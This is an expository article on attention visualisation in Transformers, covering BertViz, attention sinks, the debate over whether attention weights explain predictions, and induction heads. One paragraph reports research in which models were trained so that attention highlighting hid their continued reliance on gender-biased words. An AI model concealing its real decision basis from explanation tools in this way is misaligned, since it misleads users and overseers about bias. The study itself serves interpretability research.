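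These tests confirm that some patterns in the line diagrams are regular. They do not show that BERT's output depends on those patterns, because Clark and colleagues read the attention weights for these tests without changing them. They wanted to find out what BERT had learned rather than to explain its predictions. They consider it important if a head has learned a grammatical relation, even when the model does not always use that head for a particular task.

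### Heads that link an ambiguous word to its cue

A regular pattern can also have a simpler cause than its label suggests. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for heads that do what Uszkoreit described for "bank" and "river". They used phrases such as "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb", where the adjective shows whether the lamb is meat or an animal. They tested two models from Pythia, a family of language models built for research, with 14 million and 410 million parameters (the numbers set during training).

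In the smaller model, one head in layer 3 placed an average of 0.76 of the ambiguous noun's attention weight on the adjective. But when the researchers wrote "friendly sort of lamb", the head attended mainly to "of". It had mostly been attending to the preceding word, which was always the adjective in the original phrases. Another head in the same layer still attended to the adjective. In the larger model, several heads attended to the cue even when it was further away or was a verb instead of an adjective.

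Rivière and Trott then disabled the queries and keys of the most promising heads and measured how well each model's vectors for the ambiguous words still matched people's judgements of how closely two uses are related in meaning. In the smaller model, disabling these heads removed about 21 percentage points more of the original score than disabling other heads in the same layer. In the larger model, the difference averaged less than 1 point across layers, and there was no detectable effect in the layer with the best score. The larger model's heads therefore made less difference when disabled, although their attention patterns were more convincing. Rivière and Trott suggest that the larger model, which has 16 times as many heads, may have others that perform the same function.

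### Attention viewers in 2025 and 2026

BertViz is still in use. Gitpedia's *BertViz* page lists its last update as May 29, 2026 and counts about 8,000 stars, which are bookmarks from users of the code-sharing site GitHub. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey, describes BertViz alongside exBERT, which combines attention patterns with statistics about how the model represents selected tokens. The survey cautions against treating attention weights alone as faithful explanations. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) recommends using attention pictures to form hypotheses and removing attention heads to test them.

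*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also mentions BertViz, but calls raw attention in a single layer misleading because each layer adds its result to the existing vectors, so information also travels outside the heads. One remedy, attention rollout, averages the heads in each layer, gives half of the total weight to the token's own existing vector, and then combines the layers. In the earlier example, the row for "sat" had weights of 0.10 for "The", 0.70 for "cat" and 0.20 for "sat". The half-weight adjustment changes these to 0.05, 0.35 and 0.60, so the darkest line now leads from "sat" to itself. The method assumes the one-half share and does not measure how much the heads contribute.

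Several other viewers are mainly for teaching. *AnimatedLLM* (2026) lists Transformer Explainer, an interactive display of how GPT-2 predicts the next token, and LLM Visualization, which steps through each matrix multiplication.

In 2026, Anthropic's interpretability researchers presented HeadVis on their site, the Transformer Circuits Thread. They used it on Claude Haiku 3.5 and released the code with a demonstration on Google's Gemma 3. Unlike the line diagrams of 2017, HeadVis shows what a head outputs as well as where it attends. It also gives statistics over many texts, because a head can behave differently on a broad range of text than on a specific dataset.

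## Why so many lines lead to separators and the first token

In the heads shown by a viewer such as BertViz, many of the heaviest lines end on a token with no meaning. In BERT it is usually the separator, which the tokenizer puts at the end of each passage. In GPT-2 and most later models it is the first token, often a marker for the start of the text. In a grid, the same pattern appears as a dark vertical stripe. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that in Llama and other widely used models the first token often receives the largest weight in 98% of heads. A diagram of such a model that kept only the strongest line for each token would show almost nothing but lines to the first token.

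Separators and the first token are attention sinks. They contribute little, but a drawing of the attention weights cannot show this, so researchers have had to measure it in other ways.

### BERT's separators

Clark and colleagues ran 1,000 random Wikipedia segments through BERT. Most segments were 128 tokens long, and each contained two paragraphs, both followed by a separator. In layers 6 to 10, the two separators together received more than half of the attention, compared with about 1/64 if attention were spread evenly across tokens.

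Clark and colleagues suggest that a head attends to the separator when the head's function does not apply. They call this a "no-op", the programmer's term for an instruction that does nothing. In head 8-10, which links direct objects to their verbs, words other than nouns mostly attend to the separator. The separators do not seem to collect information about the whole passage for other heads to use. If they did, they should attend to many words in the passage, but more than 90% of their attention went to themselves and each other.

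"What Does BERT Look At?" used gradients to estimate how much a small change in each attention weight would affect BERT's error in predicting hidden words. From layer 5 on, where attention to the separators becomes high, the gradients for that attention were very small. Slightly changing the weights behind the heaviest lines in these layers would therefore have little effect on the error.

The test is limited because a gradient measures the effect of changing one attention weight while the others stay fixed. Attention weights add up to 1, so weight taken from the separator has to go to other tokens, which could change the output a great deal. Although the result shows that the separator's own vector adds little, BERT might still work less well with no separator to attend to.

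### The first token in larger models

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt goes to the start token in the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters. They also counted the heads with a sink, meaning heads whose average weight on the first token exceeds a threshold. They usually set this threshold at 0.3, but used 0.8 for the Llama models.

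| Model | Attention heads | Heads with an average weight above 0.8 on the first token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 46.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,120 | 73.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,128 | 78.3% |

Someone who views a random attention head in the largest model therefore has a nearly 80% chance of seeing little except lines to the start token.

Such a head may still be useful. One head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and to the start token otherwise. In the example that Barbero and colleagues plot, the start token has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest, so the head adds very little by default and a lot after an apostrophe. In a diagram of a sentence without apostrophes, the head would look useless because its lines would lead to the start token.

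Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they limit mixing. Each head adds a blend of other tokens' vectors to a token's own vector, and after many layers the vectors can become too similar. Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, compares the same problem in another kind of network to brushing dollops of paint together until only one colour is left. A head that puts most of its weight on a token with a very short value vector adds almost nothing.

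Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how much the other tokens' vectors changed. The effect spread much further when they removed the start token. But Gemma was never trained without that token, so some of the extra spread may come from the model breaking down on unfamiliar input. In small models that the researchers trained with the start token always first, removing it raised the prediction error from 2.69 to 7.56.

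Their training experiment avoids the problem. They trained models of about 120 million parameters on the same number of tokens, split into stretches of different lengths. Sinks hardly formed with stretches of 128 tokens and became much more common with longer ones, although all the models predicted text about equally well. This fits the argument, since a longer text has more tokens to mix.

### Drawing the weighted vector's length

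Kobayashi and colleagues propose a measure that combines a token's attention weight with the length of its vector:

‖α f(x)‖ = α ‖f(x)‖

Here α is the attention weight and f(x) is the value vector after the head's last matrix multiplication. An example with invented numbers shows how much the picture can change:

| Attended token | Attention weight | Length of vector | Weighted length |
|---|---|---|---|
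| separator | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| cat | 0.15 | 4 | 0.60 |
| sat | 0.05 | 2 | 0.10 |

If the designer draws the weights, the line to the separator is more than five times as dark as the line to "cat". If the designer draws the weighted lengths instead, the line to "cat" is the darkest and the line to the separator is the faintest.

BERT's separators follow this pattern. Across all heads, the rank correlation between the weight on a separator and the length of its vector was −0.69, where −1 would mean that larger weights always go with shorter vectors. It was −0.34 for the marker at the start of the input, −0.25 for commas and periods, and −0.06 for all other tokens. Weight and length thus tend to offset each other at the tokens where the darkest lines end. Multiplying the separators' vectors by their weights generally gave small contributions, which supports the no-op account.

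This partly overlaps with the gradient result. The rate at which a head's output changes with one attention weight is the vector f(x), so a short vector tends to produce a small gradient.

The weights are also misleading about common words. Kobayashi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between a word's frequency rank and the length of its vector, so rarer words tend to have longer vectors. The correlation between frequency rank and attention weight was only 0.06. BERT therefore reduces the influence of common words through their shorter vectors, which a drawing of the weights doesn't show.

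Weighted length can mislead too, because it ignores direction. If one token contributes (0.6, 0) and another (−0.6, 0), both get a dark line even though their contributions cancel. It also doesn't account for later layers, which may respond much more strongly to a short vector than to a long one pointing in another direction.

### Why sinks form

A head's weights must add up to 1, so it cannot give every token a weight of zero. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that this makes a sink unavoidable for one simple task. The input has a start token and a later trigger token. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all tokens after the start token, up to and including the trigger. Everywhere else it must output zero.

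The proof for a model with a single attention layer shows that, away from the trigger, the head must put nearly all its weight on the start token. The head has to output zero there. If it put substantial weight on ordinary tokens, their value vectors would have to be close to zero, and they would not carry the information the head needs to compute their average at the trigger. Ran-Milo also constructed a model that solves the task without a sink. It uses a different function, ReLU, which can set all the weights to zero.

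For models with several layers, the proof guarantees only that a sink appears in at least one layer and at one position. It also covers only models without feed-forward networks. The theorem shows that a sink can be necessary, but it doesn't show that the thousands of sinks in Llama are necessary. The apostrophe head in Gemma does resemble the task, since it acts on a trigger and is otherwise idle.

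If sinks exist so that heads can contribute almost nothing, a model with another way to do this should not need them. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* by multiplying each head's output by a gate, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the attending token's vector. The first token's average share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and in layer 21 from 83% to 4%. The models with gates also predicted text slightly better.

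Alibaba has since used gates in Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6, according to *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (Fu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-OSS instead adds a learned number to the softmax denominator, so the weights on real tokens can add up to less than 1. This does not always remove the stripe. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that the first token remained a sink in several heads when this method was tried, and the final design leaves it out.

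Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced how the smallest GPT-2 singles out the first token. The model adds a learned position vector to each token's vector. The feed-forward network in the first layer turns the vector for position 1 into one with a few very large entries. In later layers, these entries produce a key that closely matches the query bias, a fixed vector that a head adds to every query. As a result, every token gets a high score with the first position, whatever the two words are.

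The researchers changed one part at a time and measured the average weight that tokens in the second half of a text gave to the first token. They used 300 texts of 40 tokens each, including prose, mathematics and code.

| Change to GPT-2 | Average weight on the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the query bias to zero | 0.251 |
| Give the first token the position vector of the second | 0.017 |
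| Set the first token's word vector to zero but keep its position vector | 0.561 |
| Set the three key-matrix columns for the large entries to zero | 0.367 |
| Set three random key-matrix columns to zero | 0.563 |

Erasing the first word makes almost no difference to the attention sink, but changing the word's position nearly eliminates it. A line to the first word in a GPT-2 diagram is therefore weak evidence that the word matters.

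The mechanism does not directly explain sinks in other models, many of which develop them without a query bias or learned position vectors. In some of these models, the start token itself contributes. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) swapped the start token with the 16th token in three models. The start token remained a sink in its new position, so a sink is not always at the left edge of the grid. Another sink formed at the first position, now held by an ordinary token.

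### Whether the first token carries information

In the no-op account, the sink's vector is filler. Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues point out in *BOS Summary* (2026) that if a model's tokens attend only to earlier ones, the start token's vector cannot contain information about the rest of the text. If the model has no start token, the first word's vector likewise reflects that word alone.

The first token's presence seems to matter far more than its content. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) cites an experiment in which Llama-2-13B's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 5.40 with the original first four tokens, 5.60 with line breaks in their place and 5,158 with those positions removed.

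A vector that is the same for every text can still affect the output. Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026), in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, studied models that process video, audio and text. They argue that the sink's value vector acts as a shared bias, a fixed signal added to the output for every token. They also dispute the idea that heads with strong sinks are redundant, citing an experiment in which they removed such heads one at a time from Qwen2.5-Omni. Removing one head with a sink score of 0.78 lowered accuracy on two tests by a total of 3.9 percentage points, while removing another with a score of 0.76 raised it by a total of 1.4 points.

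This shows that a head with a strong sink can still be useful, but not that the sink's vector makes it useful. Removing a head also removes the effect of the attention it gives to other tokens. The apostrophe head could affect Gemma's output even if the start token's vector were exactly zero.

Yoo and colleagues also disrupted the sink by setting the largest entry of its key to zero, and accuracy on a set of video questions fell from 65.8% to 61.3%. The no-op account predicts a loss here too, because the attention weight that leaves the sink has to go to other tokens, and heads that were idle then add vectors where they should not.

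A better test changes the sink's value vector but not the attention weights. When Fu and colleagues set the first token's value vector to zero, the loss in performance was negligible, as the no-op account predicts.

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, ran both kinds of test on models that process images and found that two kinds of sink produce the same stripe. With the first kind, zeroing the value vector changed little but blocking attention to the sink changed a lot, as expected of a no-op. With the second kind, zeroing the value vector clearly altered the model's later vectors, so these sinks were broadcasting something to the other tokens. Replacing the value vector with the sink's value vector from a different image had a much smaller effect than zeroing it, so most of what these sinks broadcast was the same for every image, much like the shared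 bias that Yoo and colleagues describe.

In these image models, every token can attend to every other, so the results do not transfer directly to a chatbot's start token. But they show that a reader cannot tell from the stripe alone whether a sink is idle.

Sinks later in a text can carry more information, because their vectors can reflect the words before them. In *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025) examined a head with two sinks in layer 3 of Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium. The head added a common vector to all the tokens that attended to the same sink, in effect tagging them, and in layer 17 the tokens still formed groups according to their sink. They think the model uses these tags to separate parts of a text, such as the examples in a prompt. The groups show that the tags survive, but not that later layers use them. Zhang and colleagues accept the earlier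 explanations for the sink at the first token.

Zhu and colleagues changed a model so that, in a single layer, the start token could attend to the whole prompt, which it normally cannot do. With Qwen3-VL-8B, average accuracy on four tests with images rose from 77.3% to 78.6%. The sink also weakened, and attention moved towards the words and images of the prompt. The start token can therefore carry information about the input, but in an unmodified model it does not. In ordinary language models, a line to the start token is still better read as a no-op, provided a no-op can include a small fixed signal.

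### What a viewer loses by hiding sinks

Designers often leave these lines out because they show so little about the words. Clark and colleagues drew one of BERT's heads without its lines to the separator "for clarity". For most heads, ignoring the markers made little difference to the grammar scores. Leaving the markers out is reasonable if the question is which word a head attends to most, but it hides how often the head is idle.

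Rescaling the remaining lines loses more. Fu and colleagues show what is missing. Let s be the weight on the sink, and assume that the sink's value vector is close to zero. The head's output is then approximately

(1 − s) × (weighted sum of the other value vectors, with their weights rescaled to add up to 1)

In the example with the separator, s is 0.80. Rescaling turns the weights of 0.15 and 0.05 into 0.75 and 0.25, but the factor in front is only 0.20. A head with weights of 0, 0.75 and 0.25 would look the same after rescaling but produce five times the output. The weight on the sink therefore controls the size of the head's output, and a viewer that rescales, such as AttentionViz, hides that weight.

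A designer can avoid this by printing, beside each attending token, the share of its attention that the diagram hides. Another solution is to set each line's darkness by the attention weight multiplied by the length of the attended token's vector. The line to a separator or first token that contributes little then stays visible but faint, and the line stays dark if the token's vector is long enough to contribute something.

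Newer designs need different precautions. In GPT-OSS, part of the attention weight belongs to no token, so a viewer that rescales each row to sum to 1 hides how little weight the head gives to tokens, even if it shows every token. In a model with gates, the stripe is mostly gone and the grid looks easier to read, but the gate acts after the attention weights. A head can therefore have a dark line between two words while its gate reduces the output to almost nothing. The viewer has to include the gate to show what such a head contributes.

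## The movie review test of attention highlighting

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) ran a small neural network on a movie review that says "What a waste of time" near the end. The network gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive, and its attention weights, drawn as highlighted text, singled out the word "waste". Most people would take that word as the reason for the low estimate. Jain and Wallace then replaced the weights with others that highlighted "was", left the rest of the network unchanged, and got 0.01 again. They argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the estimate.

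The network is recurrent and has a single attention mechanism, like the 2014 translation model. It produces one answer for the whole text, so it has only one row of attention weights, which does not belong to any particular word.

### Agreement with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace set two conditions for a faithful explanation. The attention weights should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and different weights should lead to a different prediction.

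To check the first condition, they ranked the words of each text by attention weight and compared this ranking with two others, one based on gradients and one on the effect of leaving out each word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order differently. Identical rankings score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0.

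The table gives average values of τ for five of their tasks. For the two-class tasks, the figures are for negative reviews, baseball posts, world news and patients without diabetes.

| Task | Gradients, recurrent network | Gradients, averaging network | Leaving words out, recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews (IMDb) | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Baseball or hockey posts (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
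| World or business news (AG News) | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

On IMDb, attention and gradients ranked a little over two thirds of word pairs in the same order, compared with half by chance. Agreement was much higher in the averaging network, which processes each word separately before taking the weighted average. Jain and Wallace suspect the weaker agreement comes from the recurrent network, whose vectors mix information from different words, as they do in the 2014 translation model.

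A long text has many unimportant words, and their importance ranking is largely noise, which could lower τ. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this but point out that the same noise should affect every comparison. The gradient and leave-one-out rankings still agreed with each other better than either did with attention, by more than 0.2 in τ on average.

A low τ between attention and gradients shows that they measure different things, but not which of them is wrong, because gradients are not ground truth either. *Is Attention Explanation?*, a 2022 survey of the debate by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, describes a comparison of several other explanation methods that found only slight agreement among them. The researchers who made the comparison concluded that consistency between methods should not be a test of an explanation.

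### Shuffled and searched-for weights

For the second condition, Jain and Wallace shuffled each text's weights among its words 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. The median change for the movie review was 0.006. They found many texts where shuffling made little difference even though one word had a large weight.

For each text, they also searched for the attention weights that differed most from the original ones while changing the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of weights and 0.69 for sets that have no weighted word in common. The largest difference they found was often close to 0.69.

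The formula for the output shows how this can happen. In a task with two classes, the network computes

z = Σ_t α_t s_t

where α_t is the weight of word t and s_t is the score that its vector would get alone. It then converts z into the probability 1 / (1 + e^−z). Suppose, with invented numbers, that the recurrent network has spread the bad verdict over the whole review, so that every word's vector scores −4.6. Because the weights add up to 1, z is −4.6 for any choice of weights, and the probability is always 0.01.

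Changing the attention weights affects the output more when only a few words indicate the answer. Suppose that, in a hospital record, "insulin" scores 20 for diabetes and every other word scores −3. Reducing the weight on "insulin" from 0.3 to 0 lowers z from 3.9 to −3 and the probability of diabetes from 0.98 to 0.05. Jain and Wallace found a similar effect for patients with diabetes, where changing the weights changed the output considerably. They suggest that a few words are strong signs of the disease, and call the case an exception.

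### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlation results but reject the conclusion from the alternative weights. They argue that attention weights can't be treated as independent of the rest of the network, because the network computes them from the word vectors with a component trained together with all the others. Jain and Wallace bypassed this computation and set the weights directly. They showed that the last step of the network gives the same output for other weights, but they did not produce a network that would attend to "was" in this review and still work on thousands of others.

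The search also had a lot of freedom. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, so the search could adjust 179 weights to reach a single number, and it started afresh for each review. Shuffling the weights changed the output much more in the CNN task, which has many possible answers.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that an explanation need not be the only one. If a review contains both "waste" and "disappointing", either word could justify a negative verdict, and an explanation based on one does not disprove an explanation based on the other.

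They also object to the choice of tasks. They trained the same kind of network with uniform weights, so that every word's vector counted equally, and compared the F1 scores. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases the network finds, and a perfect score is 1.

| Task | Trained attention | Uniform weights |
|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 |
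| Short movie review sentences (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| Type of anemia in hospital records | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.775 | 0.706 |

Attention barely improves the network's performance on AG News, so it is unsurprising that other weights give the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the two news tasks from their later tests and kept SST as a borderline case. Attention makes only a modest difference even on IMDb, the source of the famous review, where using uniform weights lowers the F1 score by just 0.023.

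They also measured how much the weights vary without any attempt to change them, by training the network eight times from different random starting values. On SST the weights stayed similar. For patients without diabetes they varied widely, so the alternatives that Jain and Wallace found there are less surprising than they look. This is not reassuring for a doctor reading the highlights, because it means the highlighted words depend partly on chance.

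### A simpler model that borrows the weights

If the trained weights were arbitrary, they should not help another model. Wiegreffe and Pinter tested this with a simple network that processes each word without information about its neighbours. They either gave the network weights for combining the words or let it learn its own, and measured its F1 score.

| Source of the weights | IMDb | SST | Diabetes | Anemia |
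|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.863 | 0.812 | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.888 | 0.817 | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| Taken from the recurrent network | 0.905 | 0.824 | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| Taken from an adversarial network | 0.700 | 0.592 | 0.503 | 0.932 |

On all four tasks, the recurrent network's weights were better than those the simple network learned for itself, so they evidently pick out words that are informative about the label. This doesn't show that the recurrent network based its own predictions on those words. The recurrent network had also processed the whole text before it computed the weights. If it had already classified a review as negative and put its weight on the negative words, the weights would convey that classification as well as the choice of words.

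The adversarial networks in the last row answer Wiegreffe and Pinter's own objection, because they compute their weights in the normal way. Training rewarded them for matching the original network's predictions while attending as differently as possible. For each text it minimized

(difference in predictions) − λ × (difference in attention weights)

where the number λ sets how much the second goal counts. The constraint made a visible difference. In the phrase "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch", Jain and Wallace's method had put all the weight on one arbitrary word, whereas the adversarial network kept several words above 0.1.

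Still, on IMDb the network trained with λ = 0.001 reached an F1 score of 0.905, as good as the original's 0.902. Its predicted probabilities differed from the original's by 0.022 on average, while its weights diverged by 0.615 out of a possible 0.69. These are the weights that lowered the simple network's score to 0.700. (On anemia, the adversarial weights stayed closer to the original ones, which may be why they worked as well.)

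This result supports both sides of the debate. Ordinary training put weight on informative words, which the adversarial network could not reproduce. But that network classifies reviews just as well, and its highlighting would be a poor guide to which words indicate a good or bad film. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that researchers should be wary of treating attention as the one true account of how a model links its input to its output.

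A developer could train a model so that attention highlighting hides its bias. Pruthi and colleagues (2020), as described by Bibal and colleagues, trained models on gender-biased data and penalized attention to words such as pronouns. The models still used those words, but the highlighting no longer showed them, so users could wrongly believe that the models were unbiased. The method worked on both BERT and recurrent networks.

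### Erasing weights until the decision changes

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, looked for the weights that must be removed before the prediction changes, whereas Jain and Wallace had looked for weights that leave it unchanged. They set a weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1 and checked whether the network now chose a different class. This test is less demanding than Jain and Wallace's because the weights only have to rank the importance of the vectors they multiply, whatever mixture of words those vectors contain.

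The networks sorted questions by topic and reviews by rating, using five or ten classes. In one design, the last attention layer weights whole sentences. Erasing the sentence with the highest weight nearly always had at least as much effect as erasing a random one. But neither erasure changed the decision in 84% to 90% of texts, depending on which of the four datasets was used. This is probably partly because texts repeat information. A question about sport may mention it in several sentences, any one of which would be enough to identify the topic.

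Serrano and Smith then erased attention weights in ranked order, starting from the top, until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few erasures. They compared ranking by attention weight with ranking by each weight's gradient. In every network that mixed words before the attention layer, the texts where the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures outnumbered those where the attention ranking did by at least 1.6 to 1. In the recurrent networks that weighted individual words, they often had to erase the weights on a large part of the text before the decision changed. Highlighting only the top few words of such a text would omit most of what supported the decision.

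Networks whose word vectors mixed in only the two nearest words on either side needed far fewer erasures than recurrent networks, and networks without any mixing needed fewer still. In networks without mixing, ranking by attention was generally as good as ranking by gradient, or better. This matches Jain and Wallace's result for their averaging network, although the two studies used different tests.

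According to Bibal and colleagues, Mohankumar and colleagues (2020) tried to reduce the mixing by training recurrent networks to keep their word vectors more distinct, and the attention weights became more faithful and more plausible.

### The case for saliency methods

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, ask why researchers use attention as an explanation when saliency methods are available. The goal in such papers is usually to find which input words mattered most to a prediction. The explanation is usually meant for a developer, who needs it above all to be faithful. Saliency methods serve this goal directly because they cover the whole computation from the input words to a chosen output, while attention weights describe one step in the middle. Bastings and Filippova find it ironic that researchers judge attention by comparing it with gradients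 when they could use the gradients as the explanation.

Convenience is also a weak reason to choose attention over gradients, since computing gradients takes one line of code in common software and one additional backward pass through the network.

In the same paper, Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that saliency methods also have weaknesses. Removing a word creates a text unlike those in training, so the output may change because the input is odd rather than because the word was important. A single score per word also cannot express how words work together. Bastings and Filippova do not recommend any particular saliency method, and they consider the role of attention inside a model a legitimate subject of research. They object only to using attention weights as scores for the importance of input words.

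Bibal and colleagues reply that the model computes attention anyway, so it would be useful if the weights could also explain its predictions. That is a reason to try to make attention faithful, as Mohankumar and colleagues did, but it does not help someone who has to explain an existing model's prediction.

### What counts as an explanation, and as an alternative

Much of the disagreement between the 2019 papers is about what "explanation" means. Jain and Wallace use it to mean an account of which words were responsible for the output. Under that definition, two very different highlightings with the same output are a serious problem. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that other researchers also use the word for a plausible justification, like the reasons people give for their past actions. A second justification does not refute the first, and only tests with people can show whether either is convincing.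 Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that demanding a single explanation makes sense under Jain and Wallace's stricter definition.

The two sides also disagree about which attention weights count as alternatives. Jain and Wallace accept any weights that give the same output, even if someone inserts them by hand for one text, while Wiegreffe and Pinter accept only weights that a trained network computes by the same rule for every text.

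Jain and Wiegreffe's views had moved closer by the time they gave a joint talk, *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* (2023). Jain's side grants that the mechanism that computes the weights matters more than the weights for any one text, but asks why authors then print highlighting for a handful of examples. It also grants that a prediction can have several valid causes, but asks whether attention identifies the one the model used. Both speakers agree that attention in recurrent networks can be a faithful explanation under certain conditions, depending on the model and the data.

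Both positions can be right about the movie review. The weight on "waste" is unlikely to be arbitrary, since trained weights tend to fall on informative words. But the output stays at 0.01 when the weight is moved to "was", so the highlighting cannot support the claim that attention to "waste" caused that output.

The movie review results may not carry over to other tasks. Bibal and colleagues report a study by Vashishth and colleagues (2019) in which changing the attention weights hurt performance little when the input was a single text, but considerably in translation and in tasks that compare two texts. The review experiments are therefore weak evidence against the 2014 word grid, because its model depended on attention to find the right source words.

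### Shifting attention in GPT-2, Llama and OPT

The classifiers in the 2019 debate were small, mostly recurrent networks with one or two attention layers. Large language models have many more. Jain and Wiegreffe calculate that a Llama model with 13 billion parameters has about 160,000 sets of attention weights for a text of 100 tokens. They no longer consider attention very useful for explaining single predictions of such models, though they still think it is important for understanding how the models work.

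In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (July 2026) tested whether the behaviour of GPT-2, two Llama 3.2 models and OPT-1.3B changes when their attention does. They hypothesised that articles, prepositions and punctuation marks relay information from earlier words along the text.

The OPT results gave some support for this. When the researchers replaced the prepositions before a target word with line breaks, the target's probability fell by 0.088 on average. At 16 of 21 distances, the drop was larger than when they replaced the same number of content words. In the smaller Llama model, it was not larger at any distance.

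If attention to these tokens improves performance, increasing it should improve performance further. Dangal and Shakya added a fixed bonus of up to 2 to the attention score of every such token before the softmax, in all heads and layers. With the largest bonus, average attention to these tokens rose by 16% in OPT and 24% in the smaller Llama model. The table shows the effect on performance, in percentage points of the loss that the researchers measured over distance.

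| Model | Runs | Effect of the extra attention |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | No reliable improvement |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2 | No reliable improvement |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2 | Worse, by up to 5.0 points |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | Better by 1.6 points on average at distances of 10 to 30 tokens, worse by 0.3 at 40 to 90 |

The test is fairer than inserting weights for one text, because the model computes everything after the change in its usual way. But the researchers confirmed the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens, so attention may hardly have moved at longer distances. Both Llama results come from just two runs. And because every head got the same bonus, harm in some heads could have hidden a benefit in a few others.

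A second experiment gives less support than Dangal and Shakya claim. Each prompt contained four facts about invented names, and the model had to rank the right name above the other three. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT succeeded in 84.0% of trials and the smaller Llama model in 58.5%. Average attention fell with distance by 82% in OPT and 90% in the Llama model, so the model that kept more attention also did better, although the researchers describe the result as the opposite of what attention would predict. It is harder to explain by attention why both models improved with distance while their average attention fell. But the facts in the longer prompts were also further apart, which may have made them easier to distinguish.

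Dangal and Shakya conclude that these tokens help because of what the model has computed at their positions, not because of the attention they receive. But in a Transformer, the vector at one position can affect another position only through an attention head, so the two effects cannot be wholly separate. The experiment supports the narrower claim that raising average attention to a kind of token does not reliably improve predictions.

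Blocking a specific attention connection can have a large effect on accuracy. In *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026), accuracy fell by 26.8% on average when researchers prevented the answer options in a prompt from attending to the text the question was about. When that text came last, so that the options could not attend to it, repeating the options after it raised accuracy by 8.2% on average.

Other work from 2026 compares the attention weights of unmodified Transformers with the effects of interventions. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) examines a small model for a number theory problem with numbered input positions. Positions 11 and 13 received the most attention. Replacing internal vectors showed that position 31 had the largest effect on the output, although it received almost no attention. Position 13 came second, and position 11 was not in the top ten. The attention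 weights correctly showed that prime-numbered positions matter, but not which ones matter most.

Erasure tests have also changed to suit models that write text. Serrano and Smith warned that checking whether a decision changes is too coarse a test for language models, because almost any erasure might change the next word. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) instead removes the highest-ranked earlier parts of a model's written reasoning and measures how much the log probability of a later part falls.

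*RIFT* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely checked attention-based scores against causal effects in models that generate text. Its method scores a token by tracing the strongest single route from it to the answer through the attention weights of all layers. These scores predicted causal influence, and did so at least as well as the other attention-based scores tested. One of the others was attention flow, an older method that treats the weights as the capacities of a network of pipes. In the Qwen3 models, attention flow ranked the tokens exactly from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 prompts. Text shaded by attention flow would therefore fade steadily from the first word to the last, whatever the words were.

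## Induction heads, an attention pattern checked by intervention

The movie review experiments tested whether changing the attention weights changes the output. To explain a mechanism, researchers also need to know why a head attends where it does and what it passes on. They have worked this out most fully for the induction head, which continues a sequence that occurred earlier in the text (given A B ... A, it promotes B). If a text contains "Aunt Sally" and later a second "Aunt", an induction head at the second "Aunt" attends to "Sally" and makes it more likely as the next word.

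Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described and named induction heads in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Their model, which had two layers of attention heads and no feed-forward networks, was simple enough for them to follow the calculation through its parameters.

### Two heads and one stripe

In the sequence A B C D A B C D, an induction head at the second A attends to the first B, the token that followed A earlier. A head computes each attention score from only two vectors, one for the attending token and one for the attended token. In the first layer, the vector for B contains nothing about the token before it, so a head's score for B can't depend on whether B followed A.

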